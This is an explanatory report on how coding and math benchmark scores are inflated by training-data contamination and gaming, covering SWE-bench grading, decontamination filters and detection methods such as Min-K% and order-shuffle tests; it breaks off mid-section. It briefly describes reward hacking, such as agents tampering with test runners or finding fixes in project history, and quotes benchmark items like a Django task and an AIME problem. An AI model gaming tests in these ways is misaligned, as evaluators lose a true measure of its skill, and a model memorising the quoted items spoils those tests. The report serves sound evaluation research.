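# Contamination and gaming of coding and math benchmarks: how reliable public, secret, refreshed and custom tests are

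## What does a benchmark score measure, and what can make it misleading?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Coding benchmarks ask a model to write or repair software. Math benchmarks usually ask for a number or a formula. The score is normally the share of problems the model gets right, and public tables called leaderboards rank models by their scores.

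When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, probably the best-known coding benchmark of recent years, in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model solved 1.96% of the problems. By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had led the clean-up, but in that article it stopped reporting scores on the subset. Much of the rise surely reflects better models, but it is hard to tell how much from the score alone. Following a single problem from start to finish makes it clearer why.

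### How a coding task becomes a pass or a fail

SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source software, whose code and history anyone can read. Users report bugs in "issues". Programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests", which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each one they kept had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

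The task `django__django-11099` comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a report on Django's bug tracker, Grosse wrote that Django's username check accepted names ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. The check compared each name with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final newline. Grosse suggested replacing `^` with `\A` at the start of the pattern and `$` with `\Z` at the end, in the two places where Django used it. The programmer who took up the report found that changing the start made no difference and replaced only the `$`. That edit is the task's gold patch, the original human-written change that serves as the reference solution.

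A model taking the test receives Grosse's report and Django's code as it stood before the fix. It now works as an agent, in steps and with tools such as a command line. The harness is the software that supplies the tools, runs the model on each problem and collects its answers. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes two agents working on this task. One looked for the file in the wrong folder, then found it and edited the two patterns. It wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django settings, then a third that tested the new patterns on their own, and submitted its patch. The other agent ran Django's 494 existing tests for user accounts, and all of them passed. Both agents used Grosse's `\A` and `\Z`, so neither patch matched the human one exactly.

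That does not matter, because the grader, the part of a benchmark that decides whether an answer is correct, applies the patch to the code and runs tests that the agent never saw, without comparing the patch to the human one. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from after the fix, lists usernames that Django must reject, including one ending in a newline for each of the two patterns. Debian's older copy has no such entries. The test fails on the unrepaired code because Django accepts these names. With `\Z` in place, Django rejects them and the test passes, whichever symbol the pattern starts with.

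A second set of hidden tests checks whether the fix broke code that already worked. These tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it. The same Django file has many candidates, such as a check that Django rejects "godzilla" as too common a password. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 tests of this second kind per task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) labels the two sets FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. The agent must pass every test in both sets to get any credit.

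A pass means that the patch satisfied a particular set of tests, not necessarily that it is a good repair. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers were strict, or at least inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. The maintainers rejected some patches for style, which the tests were never meant to measure, and others because they did not fix the bug. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human colleague would.

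### How a program marks a math answer

Math benchmarks tend to be simpler to grade. The 2025 AIME, an American school competition, opens by asking for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. The solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* rewrites the quotient:

(9b + 7) / (b + 7) = 9 − 56 / (b + 7)

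For this to be a whole number, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 1, 7, 21 or 49. Only 21 and 49 exceed 9, so the answer is their sum, 70. A solver who forgets the condition on b adds all four values, gets 78 and scores zero, the same score as for a meaningless answer.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, so the grader only has to compare two integers. Answers with fractions or roots are harder to grade because the same value can be written in many ways. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the math evaluation project MathArena, describes a grader that read answers with algebra software and asked the model to restate any answer it could not parse. A second AI model also judged each answer, and people reviewed the disagreements, which involved fewer than 1% of answers. In August 2026 the project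 switched to a reader based on an AI judge.

These checks grade only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a model gets the same mark whether it works out 70, guesses it or has memorized it from a website.

### From single passes to a leaderboard

Johnson and Helm write the benchmark score as an average. If a benchmark has M tasks and a system passes task j with probability p_j, then

score = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M) / M

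The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers run each task once or a few times and report the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The score also depends on how many tries the model gets. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) from the chance that all k succeed. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

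A score also depends on the harness, the software used to run the model on the benchmark. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from a DeepSeek model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another harness. A leaderboard that mixes harnesses therefore reflects differences between harnesses as well as between models.

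### Contamination, reward hacking and faulty grading

A model learns from its training data, a vast body of text and code, much of it from the public web. The training cutoff is the date after which no more data was added. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the benchmark's problems or answers are in that model's training data, word for word or in equivalent form. Contamination does not always change the score, because a model does not retain everything it trains on. It starts to matter when the model has memorized the specific content, meaning it can reproduce it.

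For example, OpenAI's 2026 study describes a probe in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only the Django task's ID and wrote out the gold patch, including the line numbers. Like the Django programmer, Gemini kept the `^` and changed only the end of the pattern, whereas both agents in Johnson and Helm's examples followed the bug report and changed the start as well. Two agents are a small sample, but the line numbers are stronger evidence of memorization because nobody can work them out from an ID. The probe does not establish that Gemini uses this memory when it takes the actual test, but it does mean that a pass on this task would be weak evidence of skill.

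Reward hacking is getting credit through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. An agent that could tamper with the software that runs the tests might make every test report success. Another form is runtime leakage, in which the agent finds the answer during the test, online or in the project's own files, rather than remembering it from training. A software project's files normally include its full history, which for an old bug contains the human fix. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks both routes by giving its agents no network access and deleting all project history later than the issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

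Weak tests can accept bad patches, as METR's maintainers found, and overly specific tests can reject good ones. In 2024, OpenAI described an example of the second problem from the original SWE-bench. In this task, a user of the library scikit-learn asks why a setting called `copy` has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the software issues a warning with one exact wording, which the library's maintainers had settled on in a discussion that the agent cannot see. These problems arise because programmers wrote the tests to accompany their own fixes rather than to judge other people's.

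It is also sometimes hard to tell a hack from a good answer. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a gap in the airline's policy to find the customer a better solution than the test's designers had planned for, but the grader counted it as a failure.

### A worked example with 100 tasks

In this invented example, two models take a benchmark of 100 tasks. Assume that neither model could otherwise have solved the tasks where it recalled the answer or hacked the tests, and that the tests reject every honest but wrong answer.

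| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by solving the task | 50 | 62 |
| Passed by recalling the answer | 12 | 2 |
| Passed by a hack | 8 | 0 |
| **Reported score** | **70%** | **64%** |
| Solved, but the grader rejected the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Not solved, and failed | 20 | 26 |
| **True solve rate** | **60%** | **72%** |

The true rate is the reported score, minus the recalled and hacked passes, plus the correct answers that the grader rejected. For model A that is 70 − 12 − 8 + 10 = 60, and for model B it is 64 − 2 − 0 + 10 = 72. A leads by six points on the leaderboard, but B's true rate is twelve points higher. Errors can also cancel by chance. If the grader had rejected 20 correct solutions among A's 30 failures, A's true rate would have matched its reported 70%.

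Subtracting every recalled task from a model's score can be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of them without recall. Unfair tests also increase the advantage from contamination, since someone who has seen the answer can meet requirements that an honest programmer wouldn't know about. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting named `edit_only` that the task never asks for. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the setting and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

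### Public, secret, refreshed and custom tests

Benchmark builders have tried several ways to keep scores reliable. SWE-bench is a public test, so anyone can download the problems and answers. Other groups can therefore repeat results, find mistakes and compare their models on the same tasks. Johnson and Helm could study 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified because the systems' builders had published complete records. The drawback is that the answers are on the web, where developers collect training data for new models.

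A secret test withholds its problems from the public and, ideally, from the companies whose models it ranks. Builders choose secrecy to keep answers out of training data, but the secrecy is often partial. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 12 of the 338 problems in the full FrontierMath benchmark are public, and OpenAI, which funded the work, has exclusive access to a subset.

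The builders of a refreshed test keep adding new problems, so they can score a model on those that appeared after its training cutoff. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models this way, on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that SWE-bench could grow in the same way, but Brand and Denain observe that its set of issues has not changed since October 2023. A new problem can still be familiar to a model. Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, relayed the finding that problems similar to some on the new AIME had been online for years.

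A company or team builds a custom test for its own use and usually does not publish it. Custom tests appeal mainly because they are relevant to the team's own work. A firm that wants an agent for its billing software learns little from a task about Django usernames. Such tests can be small, and Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on failures they have seen.

These categories overlap, since most custom tests are also secret and a refreshed test may become fully public once the models have been scored. A test can be both custom and hard to game, because "custom" describes only who built it and for whom. How far to trust a test depends on who can see the problems, how well the grader resists loopholes, and who can check the result, and these vary separately. A company could write 50 excellent problems and keep them secret, but its custom test would still be very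 easy to game if the agent could edit the files that decide whether it passed. Sealing off the grader would make the same test hard to game, but outsiders would still have to take the company's word for the score unless it let someone in to check.

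## How do test answers get into training data, and can they be filtered out?

Benchmark problems are scattered through the text that developers collect for training, so contamination can happen without anyone cheating. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, mentions three sources: web pages that quote the problems, public datasets that include test questions, and synthetic data (text that other AI models wrote) based on benchmark problems. Coding tasks can also get into training data because they often come from public software projects that developers download for training anyway.

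### How the answers get in

Training data that includes Django's current code also includes the fix for the username bug. Some training sets also pair fixes with the problems they solve. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes one that draws on GitHub pull requests, including their linked issues and code changes, so a single record can contain both the question and the answer to a SWE-bench task. The developers therefore removed samples related to SWE-bench Verified.

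Copies of solutions also turn up in unrelated projects. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) reports a search of two public collections of training data, The Pile and The Stack, for the reference solutions to two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, and MBPP is a set of short beginner exercises. The researchers found the stretches of code that needed the fewest character edits to match each solution, then ran the 500 closest through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and spacing.

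The Pile contained perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval solutions and 3.6% of MBPP solutions. The Stack contained perfect matches for 18.9% and 20.8%, respectively, even though its makers had already filtered it for both benchmarks. These figures are approximate. The detector gave a perfect score to one function that counts numbers at or below zero, although the MBPP solution counts those at or above zero. It also could not find correct solutions that took a different approach.

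Web pages can reveal an answer without containing the test item. Art of Problem Solving hosts worked solutions to the AIME, and a project's release notes list new features by version. GPT-5.2 may have learned of Django's `edit_only` setting from release notes, though only OpenAI could confirm it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that discussions and fragments of solutions can stay in the data after a developer removes the original questions.

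Test sets sometimes end up in training data by mistake. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the data for the last training stage contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the benchmark ZebraLogic. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

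Synthetic data is harder to trace. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems. One of them asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the model may have produced it without drawing on HumanEval.

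### Filters that match text

Decontamination means filtering test problems out of training data before training. The usual method looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the filter worked like this:

1. Convert the test questions and the training text to lower case and strip the punctuation.
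2. Find every run of 13 words that appears in both.
3. Ignore runs that match more than ten training documents, since these are mostly stock phrases and legal boilerplate.
4. Cut each remaining match out of the training document, along with a window of 200 characters around it.
5. Discard leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and drop the whole document if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces.

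The third step could also leave a test question in the training data if more than ten pages quote it. The filter also had a bug that left long documents such as books untouched. OpenAI discovered the bug when retraining the model would have cost too much, and left several affected benchmarks out of the paper.

OpenAI checked GPT-4's exam questions for contamination by matching characters instead of words. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question and searched for them in the training data. A question counted as contaminated if any of the three turned up. OpenAI then recalculated GPT-4's exam scores without the contaminated questions but left the training data unchanged.

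Both rules give a yes or no, but some developers measure the degree of overlap. *daVinci-Dev* uses this ratio for HumanEval:

leakage ratio = (13-grams that the test item shares with a training example) / (all 13-grams in the test item)

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) applies a similar idea to 50-character stretches. It labels a test item "dirty" if at least 80% of its stretches appear in the training data, and "clean" if fewer than 20% do.

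Matching shorter runs catches more copies but also flags more text that wasn't copied, especially in code, where programmers often write the same few lines. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, reports a filter that removed any file sharing 13 consecutive tokens (the small units into which models split text) with a benchmark solution. It removed 907 of 404,720 files, and 380 of those matched one generic way of splitting a list. Removing them all made sense because they were only 0.2% of the files. *K2-Horizon* uses runs of only eight tokens, and even in the worst-affected part of its data, only 0.026% of documents matched. The report says the filter will not find paraphrased or translated problems.

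Benchmark makers can add a canary string to their files, a unique marker (usually a long random sequence) that lets developers find and exclude those files. Searching for one exact string takes little compute and produces almost no false alarms. If a model can recite the string, that suggests it trained on a file containing it. But canary strings only work if developers choose to search for them and the files still carry them. Someone who posts a problem on a forum is unlikely to copy the marker too. Canary strings are also little use for a benchmark like SWE-bench, because the answers were in the original software projects long before anyone built the test.

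### A reworded problem that passes

One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword the problem. The new version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and changes the other sentences in the same way, but the arithmetic and the answer stay the same.

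The original has 52 words, so it contains 40 runs of 13 words (52 − 13 + 1). Counting words as tokens, a verbatim copy shares all 40 runs and has a leakage ratio of 1, while the reworded version shares none and has a ratio of 0. Even a five-word filter would miss the reworded version, because the longest shared runs, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", are four words each. The GPT-4 check also misses it, because it requires a shared stretch of 50 characters with spaces removed, and the longest here is "muffinsforherfriends", at 20.

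Much lighter editing would also have worked. Changing every 13th word of the original, four words in all, leaves no run of 13 intact.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

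A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. It is hard to decide how high the value must be to flag a question. Yang and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

Their solution uses embeddings only to find candidates. For each test problem, the search picks the most similar training examples, and a strong language model (they used GPT-4) judges whether each one is a rewording. They tested several methods on 200 pairs of HumanEval problems, half rewordings and half random pairs, and scored each method by F1, which accounts for both missed rewordings and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. On rewordings in Python, matching runs of ten words scored 0, the better of two embedding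 searches scored 0.938, and the two-step method scored 0.995. On solutions translated into C, the embedding search scored 0.774 and the two-step method scored 0.974.

Developers have started to use such methods on small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines text matching with a comparison of meaning to check 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs. Checking pretraining data, the huge body of text that a model learns from first, would involve far more pairs.

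### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the two-step search for semantic duplicates on part of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from its later training stages. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, which covers more than rewordings. For example, one MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function. Another is to check whether two lists share an element, and its duplicate is to list all the shared elements, which is slightly harder.

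The researchers computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of text, including a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For each test problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge them. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

Researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The CodeForces figure falls to 28.4% when counting only problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

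The paper calls these figures lower bounds because searching beyond the 100 closest matches would very likely turn up more duplicates for CodeForces. The judge also missed some duplicates among 190 pairs that the researchers labeled by hand, rejecting 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But it accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Such errors can inflate the figures when each problem has hundreds of candidates, because one wrong acceptance is enough to count the problem as duplicated. The second check should reduce this risk, but the figures still depend on the two models' judgment.

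Few of the duplicates look like leaked tests. In a sample of 2,350 pairs, 15.3% of the CodeForces duplicates and 2.2% of the MBPP duplicates repeated the problem nearly word for word. The most common kind of duplicate was a different problem that the same algorithm solves (63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP).

It is therefore unsurprising that text filters do badly on them. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and measured what share of the duplicate pairs each would have removed:

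| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| These and three others combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered this data and had probably removed some of the easiest copies before the search began. Even so, most semantic duplicates would probably remain after a developer ran all of these filters.

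The researchers also reviewed nine model releases from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every specific method the developers named compares text. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details. The computing required probably doesn't fully explain why developers so rarely report filtering by meaning. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight high-end chips, so the full pretraining data might take 200 days on the same eight. Large developers have thousands of such chips.

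Developers acknowledge that some memorization gets past their defenses. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes footnotes from the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 launches that mention signs of memorization on SWE-bench-family benchmarks. Outsiders can search Olmo's training data but not that of these two models, so they have to probe the models instead.

### How much the duplicates raise scores

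Yang and colleagues tested an extreme case by training models on rewordings of entire test sets. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B, a version built for coding, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on rewordings can therefore raise scores almost as much as training on the test itself, but no ordinary training set would contain so many of them.

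Riddell and colleagues studied models that had not been deliberately contaminated. StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the others. Results from CodeGen-NL suggest that those 104 problems were not simply easier. It was trained on The Pile, which contained only two of the solutions, and it solved 11.5% of the 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. This is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase, although the model still failed some problems for which similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data.

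Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates of some problems also help a model with the rest of the benchmark. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small dataset) with copies or duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark. Then they tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

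| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Half used in training | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
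| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On the mysteries, the model improved by about 20 points on problems that were not in the fine-tuning data in any form, while its control score barely changed. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at related ones. Training on text that was only similar to the test problems did not produce the same gains, so the topic alone does not explain them.

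The other two benchmarks fit this account less well. Semantic duplicates did not help with held-out ZebraLogic puzzles, and Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on MBPP itself. This suggests that the model learned something about programming.

The evidence for shallow generalization therefore comes mostly from the mysteries, where the control was weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control, and random guessing would get about 24%, so the control may have been too hard to show an improvement. Some of the gain also came from the quality of the explanations. The model's MuSR scores reached 86% when it learned from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 82% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

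The researchers then tried to match a realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates of a typical MBPP problem. They applied this rate to the mysteries by adding four duplicates of each of 125 problems to 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on the held-out mysteries than the same models trained without the duplicates, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

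The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. There was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse. The "realistic" duplication rate comes from Python exercises, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of the mysteries in Olmo's data. Four copies per problem may be realistic, but together they made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. All three models are small, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the leading models.

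### Cheating or ordinary learning?

Deliberately training on the test questions is cheating, but training on most semantic duplicates is hard to call cheating. The exercise that asks for the volume of a sphere has duplicates because programmers sometimes need to calculate that volume. A developer who deleted every such function from the training data would make the model worse at programming just to keep a benchmark clean.

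Some cases are less clear. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem and a test problem that differ in little more than names and numbers. Emil turns 24 in one and Diane turns 30 in the other, and each is then half as old as one person and twice as old as another. They suspected that a model trained on such pairs would memorize the pattern without learning to handle new patterns, but they left open whether to call this contamination.

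Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, suggest a separate term, "training on the test task", for the legitimate end of this range. It means using knowledge of what a benchmark involves to prepare a model, without using the benchmark's questions. A developer might add exercises in the same format, or choose the training data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. The paper says this is not malpractice but makes comparisons between models misleading.

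To measure the effect, the researchers compared 56 models from before and after November 2023 using this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise, α is how fast they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K, shrank it to half a point on both.

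Memorized answers probably do not explain the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. The newer models seem to have been better at that kind of question. They may have been better at other things too, and these models are now old. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test, which is difficult when a company does not let outsiders fine-tune its model.

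Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model trained on every common task its users need is useful, however shallow its generalization, but they say developers should then be open about what the scores measure. A company whose work resembles the benchmark seems to have little to worry about. For anyone else, the paper's most useful recommendation is to report a second benchmark from the same field alongside the first, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If a new model gains ten points on the first benchmark and none on the second, most of the gain probably comes from training on tasks similar to those in the first.

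## How is contamination detected when the training data is secret?

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself, and what they can find depends on their access. Anyone who downloads an open model can see the probability it assigns to each token of a text, while users of commercial models usually see only the output.

### Token probabilities

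At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training data, so a problem the model has seen should get higher probabilities than a similar one it has not. Membership inference uses such clues to work out whether a text was in the training data. Researchers call texts from the training data "members" and all others "non-members".

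The simplest measure is perplexity, which averages over all N tokens of a text x:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

A low value suggests that the model has seen the text, but plain, predictable prose gets a low value too. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the least predictable tokens. In "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", nothing before the 16 points to that number, so a model that gives it a high probability has probably seen the sentence. Their method, Min-K% Prob, takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms:

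Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), summed over the E least likely tokens

Shi and colleagues set K to 20, which selects two tokens from a ten-token text. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (−4.61 − 3.22) / 2 = −3.91. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is (−1.61 − 1.20) / 2 = −1.41, which makes it more likely that the text was in the training data. The tester still has to choose a threshold, ideally using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

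To test how well this works, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a collection of 394 old Wikipedia pages about events and 394 pages about events after the start of 2023. The older pages count as members of the training data, and the newer ones as non-members because the tested models' training data dates from before those events. Results are given as AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Over five models, Min-K% averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. Both are better than guessing but far too unreliable to show that a model was trained on a particular problem. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts, so it is likely to be harder for short math problems.

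Rewording easily defeats text filters, but it barely affected Min-K%, which averaged 0.72 on the original pages and 0.71 on paraphrases. This may reflect a flaw in WikiMIA rather than a strength of the method. The training data of a model from 2022 covers the events of 2015 on many other pages and doesn't cover those of 2023 at all, so a method could tell the two groups of pages apart by topic, whether or not the model was trained on the specific page. Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a successor to Min-K%, reports results on it and on a second collection designed for models trained on The Pile.

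A second experiment by Shi and colleagues avoids the problem of dates. They mixed 200 examples from each of four question sets into ordinary text, about 27 million tokens in all, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it for one pass. They kept another 200 from each set out of the training text as non-members. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.86, only slightly ahead of perplexity at 0.84. Conditions were favorable because the questions came at the very end of the model's training. When they cut the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) to a tenth, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on one question set and from 0.74 to 0.56 on another.

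*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% also tends to misclassify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for this by comparing each token's probability with those of the alternatives, but it needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

### Testing for the published order

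*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the order of the questions. Most benchmarks are published as a file that lists the questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file should not tend to give that order a higher probability than any other. With three questions there are six possible orders, so such a model would rank the published one first only one time in six.

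Real benchmarks have far too many orders to try them all, so the tester shuffles the questions m times and computes a p-value:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffles and the model gives two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. A model that had not seen the file would produce a value this low only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, so stronger evidence requires many more shuffles. One of Oren and colleagues' results, a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, would have needed roughly 100 billion.

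They got it with a cheaper version of the test. It cuts the file into blocks of neighboring questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. If the model never saw the file, these differences should average zero. Say that five blocks give differences of 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so

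t = 2 / (1.58 / √5) = 2.83

With five blocks, that gives a p-value of about 0.024. Oren and colleagues used 50 blocks. More blocks can lower the p-value quickly, because the published order only has to score slightly higher than the average shuffle, as long as it does so consistently across blocks.

To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of around 1,000 examples each, with the number of copies varying from 1 to 100. The test gave p-values near zero for every set with ten or more copies, and it sometimes worked with only two. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test with a strict threshold of 0.001. It, however, flagged several benchmarks for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B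 and Gemma 7B, but none for the base version of Gemma. The benchmarks may have entered Gemma's data during the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

This is the only method in this section with a mathematical limit on false alarms, but the limit holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Problems in a math competition usually get harder from first to last, so a model might assign the published order a higher probability without having seen the exam. An AIME paper also has only 15 problems, far fewer than 1,000.

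The test also misses a lot of contamination because it only detects a file that the model saw in its published order. It does not detect a problem that someone copied to a forum, or a semantic duplicate. For SWE-bench, the main risk is that models train on the original software projects, where the fixes do not appear in the benchmark's order.

### Continuing the code and naming the file

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) point out in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that probability-based methods do not work on commercial models, because outsiders cannot see their internals. The paper's tests need only the model's written output.

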